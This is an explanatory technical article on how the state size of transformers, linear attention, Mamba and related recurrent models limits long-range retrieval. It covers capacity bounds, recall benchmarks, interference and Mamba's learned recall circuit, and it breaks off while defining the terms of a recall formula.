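# Fixed-size and growing state in sequence models: how state capacity limits long-range retrieval

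## What does a language model carry forward as it reads?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it needs some record of what it has already read, and families of models differ mainly in the kind of record they keep. Transformers, the standard design since the late 2010s, store an entry for every piece of text, so their record grows with the text. Recurrent models keep a record of constant size and rewrite it at every step. They were the usual choice for translation and language modelling before transformers displaced them. Newer versions, including linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba, have revived interest in recurrent models because a constant-size record reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs. However, they tend to do worse than transformers at retrieving a specific detail from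 far back in the input.

A fixed-state model carries forward a record whose size does not depend on input length, while a growing-state model's record gets larger as the input gets longer.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) splits each layer into two steps. One mixes information between positions in the text, and the other is a small feedforward network that works on each position alone and so needs no record of the past. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.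 To write text, it picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

In a transformer the mixing step is attention. At position t the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. A rough picture is a filing system. The value is the content a position offers to later positions, the key is the label on that content, and the query is the label the current position is looking for. Softmax attention compares the query with every key so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

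o_t = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

Both sums run over all positions up to t. The dot product q_t · k_i measures how well query and key match (real models divide it by the square root of the vector's dimension first). The weights are positive and add up to one, but the exponential can make them very uneven. A key whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a query can single out one value among thousands.

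The attention weights depend on the query, and the layer has no query for position t until token t arrives. It cannot sum the old values in advance, since a later query may give a large weight to any one of them, so it has to keep them all. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) writes this as concatenation, with the layer appending a key to one list and a value to another at each step. These lists form the key-value cache. Its size is proportional to the number of tokens read, and so is the time to process each new token, because the layer compares the new query with every stored key.

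The cache is separate from the model's weights. Training sets the weights, which stay the same for every input, while the cache starts empty for each new text. A model with billions of weights can still store very little information about the text it is processing.

### Linear attention: one matrix in place of the list

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that a small change to the formula removes the need for the list. Drop the exponential and the division, and attention becomes

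o_t = Σ_i (q_t · k_i) v_i

The query now enters each term only through a plain multiplication, so it can come out of the sum. Write k_i v_i^T for the outer product of key and value, the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the key times the b-th number of the value. Then (q_t · k_i) v_i is the same vector as (k_i v_i^T)^T q_t, and the whole sum collapses:

S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T, with output o_t = S_t^T q_t

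The layer adds each new key-value pair into one matrix S_t and can then discard the pair. S_t is the layer's recurrent state, the only thing it carries from one token to the next. The state size S, without a subscript, is the number of entries in S_t.

Suppose the layer uses vectors of two numbers and reads key (1, 0) with value (5, 2), then key (0, 1) with value (7, 1). The state is now a matrix with rows (5, 2) and (7, 1). The query (1, 0) returns exactly (5, 2), and the query (0, 1) returns exactly (7, 1), because the two keys are at right angles. A matrix with two rows can hold only two such keys, so after a third is stored, a query can return a mix of the stored values, an error known as interference.

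The original version of linear attention, by Katharopoulos and colleagues, also passes keys and queries through a function that makes every entry positive, and divides the output by a running total so that the result is still a weighted average. No such function with a finite-size output reproduces the softmax exactly, so linear attention is a substitute for softmax attention, not a faster way to compute it. Schlag and colleagues point out that, apart from the normalisation, the core recurrence matches the "fast weight" networks that Schmidhuber described in 1991, in which one network writes outer products into the weights of another.

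A linear state update gives a model an advantage over older recurrent networks in training, because hardware can process all positions of a text in parallel. The model needs to update its state step by step only when it generates text.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines a fixed-state model as a finite set of possible states with two rules. The update rule takes the old state and the next token and returns a new state, and the output rule depends only on the state. The definition applies whatever formula the model uses, and it does not limit the number of weights or the computation per update, so any limit that follows from it comes from the size of the state alone.

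### Forgetting and overwriting

Plain linear attention updates its state only by adding to it. If key (1, 0) appears again in the toy case with a new value, (9, 4), the first row becomes (14, 6), the sum of the old and new values. The query (1, 0) then returns a value that never appeared in the text. State entries also tend to grow with input length. Most current recurrent models use one or both of two remedies.

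The forget gate shrinks the old state before each write:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

The factor α_t lies between 0 and 1, and in most versions the layer computes it from the current token. Each token's contribution to the state is multiplied by every later factor. With a constant factor of 0.99, a fact from 1,000 tokens ago keeps about 0.004% of its original strength; with 0.999, it keeps 37%. Long-range recall with a forget gate therefore depends on the factor staying extremely close to 1 for most of the text. The gate also scales the whole state at once, so it weakens unrelated facts along with the one being replaced. In the toy case, a factor of 0.5 leaves (11.5, 5) in the first row, which is still a mixture, and cuts the unrelated second row from (7, 1) to (3.5, 0.5).

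The delta rule aims at the one entry that needs changing:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

Here I is the identity matrix and β_t is a write strength between 0 and 1, which also depends on the current token. Schlag and colleagues adapted the rule for linear attention from a 1960 learning rule. In their derivation, the layer first retrieves the value the state currently returns for the new key, v̄ = S_(t-1)^T k_t, then adds the correction β_t k_t (v_t − v̄)^T to the state. For a key of length one, the updated state returns (1 − β_t) v̄ + β_t v_t, a blend of the old and new values, and with β_t = 1 it returns exactly the new value. In the toy case, that gives (9, 4) in the first row and leaves (7, 1) unchanged in the second. When keys overlap, removing what is stored along one key also removes part of what the state holds under similar keys.

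Several recent designs combine a forget gate with the delta rule, because the gate can clear stale material without knowing which key it belongs to and the delta rule cannot. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) collects the update rules of ten models in one notation, and the table gives most of them. Diag(α) S multiplies each row of the state by its own factor, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

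| Model | New state S_t | What happens to old content |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | a_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | One factor per head shrinks it |
| RWKV-5 | Diag(α) S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | Each row shrinks at a fixed rate |
| RWKV-6, Gated Linear Attention | Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | Each row shrinks at a rate that depends on the input |
| DeltaNet | (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | Delta rule |
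| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | Delta rule and one factor per head |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | Delta rule and one factor per row |
| RWKV-7 | [Diag(α_t) − (a_t ⊙ k̂_t) k̂_t^T] S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | One factor per row, plus an erase step aimed at one key direction k̂_t |

RWKV is a family of open recurrent language models. Its versions in the table move from fixed decay, to decay that depends on the input, to something close to a delta rule with a gate in version 7 (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*). The RWKV models also add a few terms when they read out the state, while the other models in the table share the output S_t^T q_t.

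Mamba developed from state-space models, which began as descriptions of continuous systems. Their basic recurrence is h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t with output y_t = C_t^T h_t, where x_t is the input, h_t is the state, and A_t, B_t and C_t are matrices. In early state-space models these matrices were the same at every step. Mamba computes them from each token, so one token can change the state substantially while another has little effect.

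A Mamba layer resembles linear attention when its channels are written side by side in one matrix. B_t acts as the key, C_t as the query and the inputs as the values. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) removes the gating and nonlinear parts from a single Mamba layer and sets its decay to 1. The result is linear attention preceded by a short convolution, a filter that mixes each token with its immediate neighbours to the left. The convolution matters because a label and its content are usually adjacent in text, and it lets a single write pair a token with the one before it.

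In the original Mamba, each entry of the state has its own decay. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) simplified this to a single number per head at each step. The result, Mamba-2, is linear attention with a forget gate. It is slightly less flexible but trains much faster, which made larger states practical.

### How many numbers is that?

Attention layers split their work among several heads, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. Lindqvist and Orvieto train language models of about 340 million weights in which every layer has 8 heads of dimension 128. Under linear attention each head keeps a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, so the state size is

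S = 8 × 128 × 128 = 131,072

For each token, a softmax attention layer of the same shape stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value in each of its 8 heads, or 8 × 2 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. The recurrent state holds 131,072 numbers, as many as the key-value cache for 64 tokens, perhaps two or three sentences.

Up to that point, the transformer's record is smaller than the recurrent state, but it quickly becomes much larger as the input grows. These models have 20 layers, and at two bytes per number the recurrent states of all 20 take about 5 megabytes, whatever the length of the input. The cache takes about 336 megabytes at 4,096 tokens, the text length Lindqvist and Orvieto trained on, and about 10.7 gigabytes at 131,072 tokens.

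The recurrent model may be able to recall more than 64 tokens, because the comparison only counts numbers and a cache stores text inefficiently. The cache uses 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, far more than it needs to identify which of 32,000 tokens came next. But a model won't necessarily learn to pack its state well.

A growth schedule, a rule for how large the state may be after a given number of tokens, can be fixed, linear or anything in between. The size of the state determines the amount of computation, as long as the model reads the whole state once for each new token. In the table below, the fixed, square-root and linear rows come from *Key-Value Means* (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, 2026), and the logarithmic row follows from the same assumption. N is the number of tokens read so far, and O(·) gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

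| Growth of the record | Memory after N tokens | Time for the next token | Time to read all N tokens | Growth in memory from 4,096 to 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | O(1) | O(1) | O(N) | none |
| Logarithmic | O(log N) | O(log N) | O(N log N) | 1.7 times |
| Square-root | O(√N) | O(√N) | O(N^1.5) | 16 times |
| Linear (full attention) | O(N) | O(N) | O(N²) | 256 times |

The omitted constants can matter a good deal in practice, as the 64-token crossover shows. Parallelism can too, because full attention can process all positions of a prompt at once, while recurrent models mostly work through it in chunks. The column for reading all N tokens counts total work, so it can mislead about waiting time on a large machine.

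### Three tests of recall

Researchers mostly use three synthetic tests to measure what a record retains. Copying and multi-query recall fill the record with random material, and the model needs all or most of it. A needle test requires the model to keep one small item through a lot of irrelevant text. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind produced it.

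Jelassi and colleagues define a copying task in which the model reads a start marker, a string of random tokens and a marker that means "copy", and must then reproduce the string exactly. If the string is "t g g a x", a model that has just written "g" and looks up what followed "g" in the input finds two answers, "g" and "a". To choose correctly, it needs to match on the last few tokens or track its position some other way.

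Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help, and the amount to remember is proportional to the length of the string. Jelassi and colleagues use strings of letters and mostly count a string as correct only if every token is right.

Lindqvist and Orvieto instead score individual tokens under teacher forcing, so the model always receives the correct earlier part of the copy, even after a mistake. Accuracy per token is much higher than accuracy on whole strings. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per token would get a 300-token string entirely right about one time in twenty. They also run the task on ordinary prose, where a model can guess some tokens from the wording alone, so they compare each score with the same model's score without the original passage.

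**MQAR.** Multi-query associative recall tests whether a model can return a value when its key appears again. Arora and colleagues, who devised it, illustrate it with the sequence

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

followed by the queries A, C, F, E and B. The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The real-language counterpart is a name: a story introduces Tim Rice, and when "Tim" comes up again pages later, the model should expect "Rice".

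Earlier versions of the test had a single query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Several recurrent and convolutional models passed them but still did worse than transformers on repeated phrases in real text. Arora and colleagues therefore made the test harder and closer to real text, with many queries at varying positions and a large vocabulary.

Details vary between studies. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's version, the vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, so a random guess at the value is right about once in 4,096 tries. The sequence starts with all the key-value pairs, with no key repeated, followed by queries scattered through filler. The full sequence has six times as many tokens as pairs.

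Koren and colleagues fill the gaps with random tokens, which makes the test stricter. In their example, the pairs are A 6, B 3 and C 7, and the sequence then runs B 2 5 0 9 C 4 A 8 1. At the second B, the model has to output 3, although the next token in the sequence is a random 2. The pairs are new and random in every sequence, so the model has to get the answers from its record of the input, not from its weights.

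**Needle tests** hide a short fact, the needle, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and ask about it at the end. Work on recurrent models often uses the versions from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024). A typical needle reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the prompt ends by asking for the magic number for "long-context". Three variants with a single needle are labelled S1, S2 and S3, and these labels are unrelated to the state size S.

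- S1 hides a seven-digit number in a few short sentences repeated over and over, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue."
- S2 hides the same kind of number in essays by the investor Paul Graham.
- S3 hides a random identifier of 32 characters in those essays.

Hsieh and colleagues run each test at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples at each length, and count an answer as correct if the hidden string appears in the output.

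S1 and S2 differ only in their filler. S1 repeats the same sentences, which add nothing new after the first pass, while S2 uses an essay, which keeps introducing names and phrases that a model may write into its state over the needle. The prompt also opens with an instruction to memorise the magic numbers, so the model has the information it needs to identify the needle before any filler arrives. In principle, even a small state can hold the needle, since a 32-character identifier of this kind holds at most 128 bits and the example layer's state has 131,072 numbers. A failure on a needle test is therefore weak evidence that the state was too small, and a failure to copy thousands of random tokens is much better evidence.

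Another reason S3 is harder than S2 is that the identifier spans many tokens, and Lindqvist and Orvieto note that one wrong token during generation loses the match. They also score some runs by single tokens under teacher forcing, and they add a fourth variant in which the hidden value is two ordinary words.

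## How much can a fixed-size state hold in principle?

A fixed-state model has a finite number of possible states, which limits how many different texts it can reproduce. Jelassi and colleagues prove this for their copying task. If a model has M distinguishable states and must copy a string of L symbols picked at random from an alphabet of D symbols, it gets the string wrong with probability at least 1 − M/D^L, whatever its update rule or number of weights.

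### Counting states

The proof starts when the model has just read the marker that means "copy" and is in some state s. From then on, its only input is its own output. The first output token depends only on s. The model reads that token and moves to a new state determined by s and the token, so the new state also depends only on s. The same reasoning applies to every later token, so the whole copy is a fixed function of s.

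There are D^L possible inputs, all equally likely. The model's copy depends only on which of its M states it is in after reading the input, so it can produce at most M different copies. Each copy matches only one input, so the model is right on at most M of the D^L inputs.

For example, there are eight possible strings of three binary digits, but a two-bit state has only four settings, so the model fails on at least half of the strings. Random choices during output don't help, because the same count applies for any fixed outcome of those choices.

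A state with M possible values holds log₂ M bits, and a string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D needs L log₂ D bits. If the state is more than one bit short, the probability of failing to recall the whole string exceeds one half. Beyond that point, with a 26-letter alphabet, each extra letter divides the best possible success rate by 26. Accuracy on single tokens can fall much more slowly, since a model may store the first part of the string exactly and guess the rest.

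### How a small transformer copies

A transformer avoids this limit because its record grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by matching recent tokens. In the first layer, each attention head attends only to a short stretch of recent text, with a different length for each head. The layer combines these stretches to recover the last n tokens at every position. It then builds a key from the n tokens before each position, a value from the token at that position, and a query from the n most recent tokens.

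The second layer has a single softmax head that compares the current query with all the keys, finds where the same n tokens occurred in the input, and returns the token that followed them. With n = 2, the repeated "g" in the earlier example "t g g a x" causes no ambiguity, because the pair "g g" occurs only once. At the start of the copy, fewer than n tokens are available to match, so the model uses the distance from the start and copy markers.

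This method can fail only if some run of n tokens appears twice in the input. For random strings of length L drawn from D possible tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. With 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the bound is about 20% for n = 4 and under 0.8% for n = 5. Matching one more token widens the layers by a fixed amount and divides the bound by 26, so the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

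The key-value cache still grows by one entry per token. The counting argument applies to any record, including a cache, so no model can copy random strings if its record grows more slowly than the string. Up to logarithmic factors, this transformer uses the minimum memory the task requires.

### The bound at ordinary lengths

Jelassi and colleagues give an example of how large the limit is. A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers contains 32,000 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold roughly 2,000 random tokens.

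The layer described earlier, from Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, has a state of 131,072 numbers, or 2,097,152 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a 32,000-word vocabulary takes about 15 bits, so this layer could in principle hold about 140,000 random tokens, while a key-value cache of the same size holds 64. The models train on texts of 4,096 tokens, which need about 61,000 bits. That is 3% of one layer's state, or about 0.15% of the state across all 20 layers.

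To reach the limit, the update rule would have to map every possible text to its own pattern of bits, rounding errors could never merge two patterns, and the later layers would have to decode all of them. Linear attention, which only adds up its key-value pairs, doesn't use its state this efficiently, and its measured capacity is far below 16 bits per state entry (see the next section). Even when a state has enough capacity, a model may not learn to use it, as Jelassi and colleagues point out. The counting bound therefore can't explain why a recurrent model fails to recall something from a few thousand tokens back, unless its state is very small.

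Random strings are also the worst case. If some strings are more likely than others, the model can reserve its M states for the M most likely ones, and its success rate can be as high as their combined probability. If each token of a text adds 3 bits on average, given the tokens before it, the same layer could hold about 700,000 tokens instead of 140,000. The model has to predict the text well to save this space, because it can leave out only what it can predict. In Jelassi and colleagues' tests of trained models, shuffling the words of a passage hurt recurrent models more than transformers, which is consistent with this. Compression helps least with phone numbers, identifiers and unfamiliar names, which are often what a reader wants to look up.

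### When the question comes after the text

Most uses of a model require recalling one fact from a text rather than copying all of it, but this is easier only if the model knows which fact to keep. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives a bound for when it doesn't. Suppose a text contains N independent facts of b bits each, the state holds B bits, and someone picks a fact at random after the model has finished reading. The state can hold at most B bits about all the facts together, or B/N bits per fact on average. If Nb is larger than B, the average fact loses at least b − B/N bits. With twice as many facts as the state has room for, at least half of the information about each fact is missing on average. Any file or database that the model can consult when it answers counts towards B.

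If the question comes before the text, the model needs to hold only the question and, once found, the answer, so the amount it must store no longer depends on N. In Jelassi and colleagues' lookup tests, recurrent models did far better on long inputs when the key came before the text.

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, derives a similar limit for associative recall. If a model returns each value correctly with probability 1 − ε, and the values come from a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of pairs it can recall is at most

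B / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

The denominator is the minimum number of bits of information the state must contain about a value for the model to be right that often. It comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the accuracy of a guess to the information it is based on. Because the values are independent, these minimums add up, and their total cannot exceed B.

Zhou presents the result as a conflict between constant computation per token, constant state size, and recall that grows with the length of the text, but the proof uses only the last two properties. A model with a fixed-size state can't have growing recall, however much computation it does, unless it can reread the text. Zhou's example of a slow model with a small state and full recall rereads the text, which it keeps in storage that doesn't count as state.

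The experiments use very small models, with two layers (four in the hybrids), about 70,000 to 140,000 weights, and a vocabulary of 32 ordinary tokens. Zhou counts a model as recalling a given number of pairs if its accuracy is at least 90%. The table gives the largest such number for four of the models.

| Model | Pairs recalled in 32 tokens | Pairs recalled in 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10 | 16 |
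| Gated Linear Attention | 9 | 4 |
| Linear attention | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba | 1 | 1 |

Each pair takes three tokens and the question takes two, so at most 10 pairs fit in 32 tokens. At 64 tokens, the largest number of pairs tested that fit was 16. The transformer reached the maximum at both lengths, so its true capacity could be higher.

The two linear attention models have states of 65,536 bits, for which the formula allows about 18,700 pairs. No result could have exceeded this limit, because the task has only 32 possible keys and a table with a five-bit value for each takes 160 bits. The results therefore don't confirm the theorem, although Zhou treats them as confirmation because they all fall below the limit. The best fixed-state model used about 0.04% of what the bound allows, so the experiment mostly measures how well tiny models learned the task in 8,000 training steps. Mamba also recalled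 just one pair in 32 tokens with a state four times as large, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity.

### Does written reasoning help?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method known as chain of thought. This might give a recurrent model a way around its small state. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that it does not, at least for retrieval. They study four tasks on a text of n tokens:

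- return the token at a given position
- return the token that follows a given token
- return the last token of a phrase, given the rest of it
- decide whether a token occurs more than a given number of times

If the number of bits in a recurrent model's state grows more slowly than n, the model fails at all four tasks once n is large enough, however long it reasons. The longest text from which it can reliably retrieve therefore grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. Transformers of constant size can solve all four tasks.

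In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each have a copy of the model. Alice runs the model on the text and sends Bob only the final state. Bob adds a question about one position in the text and lets the model reason until it answers. He then returns to the state Alice sent and repeats this for every other position. If the model always answers correctly, Bob recovers the complete text, so the state must have contained all of it. The reasoning can't add information about the text, because the model generates it from the state after it has finished reading. Unlike Jelassi and colleagues' count, which relies on a long output, this argument also covers tasks with a single-token answer.

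The limit can also affect problems that don't look like retrieval. Wen and colleagues consider a model that reads a list of connections between n points and has to determine whether the network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. Their proof attaches one point for each bit of a random string to one of two hubs, the first for 0 and the second for 1. A final connection then joins two points whose bits are adjacent in the string. The result is a tree if the two points belong to different hubs, but contains a loop if they share one. Because the final connection could join any adjacent pair, a model that is always right must store whether the bits differ for every such pair, which requires about n bits.

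Reasoning does help recurrent models with other problems. Under a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory, a recurrent model of constant size can solve some problems only if it writes out reasoning steps. These steps give the model more computation but don't let it remember more of the text.

The model needs access to the text itself to overcome this limit. Wen and colleagues prove that adding either a search tool or a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent ones is enough. With the search tool, the model writes a search pattern, such as "skip 40 tokens and return the next one", and a program runs it on the text and inserts the result. With either addition, a small recurrent model can solve all four tasks. Given enough written steps, it can also carry out any computation that an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time.

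The search tool has to be flexible, though, because a tool that only returns the token after a given token is not enough. Suppose every second token in a text is the same symbol and the rest are random. Looking up any random token returns the symbol, and looking up the symbol returns only one of the random tokens, so the tool can't retrieve the others. Wen and colleagues use the search tool to locate the bottleneck and don't offer it as a practical method, because no training data for it exists. Both additions also keep the text, or a cache with an entry for each token, so the complete system stores a record that grows with the text.

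Wen and colleagues tested the tree problem on networks of 16, 32 and 64 points, with models of 0.5 to 2 million weights. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the networks grew. Letting the models search removed nearly all errors. This pattern matches the theorem, but the limit it proves can't explain the errors at this size, because a 64-point network built as in the proof contains only 62 random bits, which would fit in two 32-bit numbers.

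They also tested on ordinary text, using 350 questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. Adding up to six irrelevant paragraphs in random order hurt a Mamba model more than a transformer or a hybrid with four attention layers. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all three models' performance stayed steady on inputs of the same length, so length alone did not cause the drop.

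### Without a limit on precision

Bounds that count bits hold only if each number in the state has finite precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could store an entire text, with the tokens encoded one after another in its decimal digits. This is impossible on real hardware, but the example shows that a bit count alone can't determine how many numbers a state needs, or whether one update rule uses them better than another.

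Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, bound the number of state entries directly and allow unlimited precision. In their task, a model reads a stream in which each step brings one of R keys, a random vector x and a noisy number y. The keys come in rounds, each containing all R keys in random order. Apart from the noise, y is the dot product of a fixed hidden vector and the x that last appeared with the same key. To predict the next y, the model needs a good estimate of the hidden vector, which it can build up gradually, and the x that last appeared with the next key.

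The score is regret, the total squared error beyond what an ideal predictor would make. A model that can't find the right x makes extra error at a constant fraction of steps, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

Arda and colleagues measure how many keys a model can look up by summing, over every key that could come next, the squared correlation between the model's prediction and the ideal prediction. Each key contributes between 0, if the model has lost it, and 1, if the model handles it perfectly. They study recurrent models with sigmoid forget gates, whose values vary smoothly between 0 and 1. With R keys, the sum for these models is at most a constant times the number of state entries times log R, so handling a fixed share of the keys takes at least on the order of R/log R state entries.

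The paper also constructs a recurrent model that succeeds with a number of entries proportional to R, so the bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor. Softmax attention can do the task with vectors of only about log R numbers. Attention therefore has an exponential advantage in width, but not in total memory, because it also stores a window of past tokens.

If linear functions replace the sigmoid gates, the recurrent models fail at any width, as long as the number of layers stays fixed. Linear attention also fails. Each key consists of only about log R numbers, and these models can process it only through a polynomial of limited degree, which is too simple to distinguish R keys.

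The bound holds even at unlimited precision because these models read their state with a fixed set of simple operations, which can't unpack a text from the digits of one number. A recurrent model with arbitrary update and output functions could do so, and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also assumes that only the first layer has input-dependent gates, while Mamba has them in every layer. Jelassi and colleagues' bound covers every fixed-state model but assumes finite precision.

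Arda and colleagues also trained practical two-layer models on a related prediction task, scored from 0 for ignoring the past to 1 for ideal prediction. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a transformer needed to score 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply. But when the relevant item was always a fixed number of steps back, the smallest transformer to reach 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 to do so.

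## How are facts stored in a recurrent state, and why do they interfere?

A linear attention layer adds every fact into the same matrix, so reading one fact back also returns a little of all the others. The counting bound ignores this cost, because it allows any update rule and any way of decoding the state. Suppose the layer has stored n facts, each a key k_i with a value v_i, and now receives a query q for fact m. Its output is

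o = (q · k_m) v_m + Σ_(i≠m) (q · k_i) v_i

If the keys have length one and the query equals k_m, the output is the wanted value plus interference, which is the sum of all the other stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triadic Linear Attention* that retrieval is therefore exact only if the query is at right angles to every other stored key.

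If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another. When a layer stores more than d facts, all its answers get noisier, whereas a transformer with a sliding window loses whole facts as their tokens drop out of the window.

### How fast the noise grows

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.09 for d = 128. Some overlaps between keys are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the interference grows with the square root of the number of facts, n. The interference is about √(n/d) times as long as a value, so with 128-number keys and 128 facts, the two are about the same length.

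The model can still give the right answer, because it only has to identify a token. It compares the output with a vector for each token in the vocabulary and picks the one with the highest score. The noise points in a random direction, so only a small part of it lies along any one candidate. If keys have d_k numbers and values have d_v, the right token scores about 1, and a wrong token scores about 0, give or take

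√(n / (d_k d_v))

With 128 facts and d_k = d_v = 128, that spread is only 0.09. Longer keys and longer values both reduce it.

A large vocabulary makes retrieval harder because the right token must outscore every wrong one. Among V random scores, the largest is typically about √(2 ln V) times the spread, or 4.6 times for a vocabulary of 32,000. The right token wins about half the time when this largest score equals its own score of 1, which happens at d_k d_v = 2n ln V for n stored facts. For a head with a 128 × 128 state, that is about 790 facts, roughly six times the 128 keys that could be exactly at right angles to one another.

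This estimate assumes random keys. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) separates the noise caused by squeezing keys into a limited number of dimensions from the interference caused by keys that were already similar. If a text mentions two people named Tim and the layer gives them keys with an overlap of 0.6, a query for one also returns 60% of the other's value. Adding dimensions doesn't fix this unless the model also learns to give the two people more distinct keys.

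### A test with 64-dimensional keys

In 2021, Schlag and colleagues demonstrated the limit in linear attention. Their models read a list of random key-value pairs, then a single key, and had to return its value. No key or value appeared twice. Each key had 64 numbers. The number of pairs rose from 20 to 600 in steps of 20, and they trained a new model for each number of pairs.

Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, just below the 64 directions available. When Schlag and colleagues used functions that expand each key to 128, 256 or 384 numbers, errors began near that many pairs. A method that approximates the softmax with random features never reached zero error, even with 512 features. Softmax attention did best, though it had trouble converging fully above 500 pairs.

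The estimate above would allow more than 64 facts, but this test was stricter. Schlag and colleagues trained and scored the models on the squared difference between the returned vector and the correct one, so any interference counted against a model, even if the right token would still have scored highest. They also gave each value its own coordinate, so the value vectors grew with the list and the key dimension was the only bottleneck.

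### What Mamba learns to do

Koren and colleagues looked inside trained Mamba models to find out how they solve recall tasks. In their simplified single layer, the process works like this for the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7, followed later by a second B:

1. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of D numbers.
2. The convolution puts each token next to the one before it, so that when the layer reads 3, it has B and 3 together.
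3. The layer compresses B into a key of N numbers, multiplies it with the vector for 3, and adds the result to the state.
4. When B appears again, the layer compresses it in the same way, this time as a query. The query matches the stored key, and the state returns roughly the vector for 3, plus interference.
5. The model compares the returned vector with the embedding of every token and outputs the closest.

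If N and D were both as large as the vocabulary, every token could have its own coordinate. The state would be a table with one cell for each possible pair, and recall would be perfect. With 32,000 tokens, that table would have about a billion cells. The compressed version works because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a suitable projection into fewer dimensions roughly preserves all the dot products between a set of vectors. The number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

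Koren and colleagues compare the way Mamba stores facts to a hash table, which runs each label through a scrambling function to decide where to store its content. Unlike an ordinary hash table, which puts each item in one place, Mamba spreads every fact over all the state entries that hold values.

Checking that trained models work this way is hard because many different sets of weights do the same computation. For example, rotating the embeddings and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes the weights but not the outputs. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the weight matrices together into two combined matrices that such rotations don't change. One shows which tokens the layer matches with each other, and the other shows which tokens it returns.

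If the model uses the proposed circuit, the current token should match only tokens that came first in a stored pair, and the layer should return only tokens that came second. The trained linear models had almost exactly this structure, with everything else close to zero. The pattern inside the non-zero blocks was more complicated than in the simplest version of the circuit. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the model keeping keys and values in separate subspaces, so that accidental neighbours such as "6 B" add no noise.

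They also decoded the state directly. The raw numbers look random, but projecting both the key side and the value side back to the vocabulary gives a table with marks at the stored pairs. The key side needs decoding too, which supports the idea that each fact is spread across many key coordinates.

Finally, they removed parts of a Mamba layer one at a time on a small version of MQAR, with 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128. Accuracy stayed at 100% without the decay, the gate or the activation function, and with the convolution cut from four tokens to two. Cutting the convolution to one token reduced accuracy to 6%, or about one in 16. The state still contained the values but not which key each belonged to, so the model could only guess among them. This test could not have shown any benefit from forgetting, because no key ever changes its value and the task is easy enough that every working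 version scored 100%.

### A formula for recall

From this circuit, Koren and colleagues derive the probability that a query returns the right value:

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (aN_f + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

- N is the number of entries in a compressed key.
- D is the number of entries in a token's embedding, and so in a stored value.
- N_f is the number of facts, or key-value pairs, in the text.
- V is the vocabulary size.
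- a is the number of pairs that cause interference for each fact.
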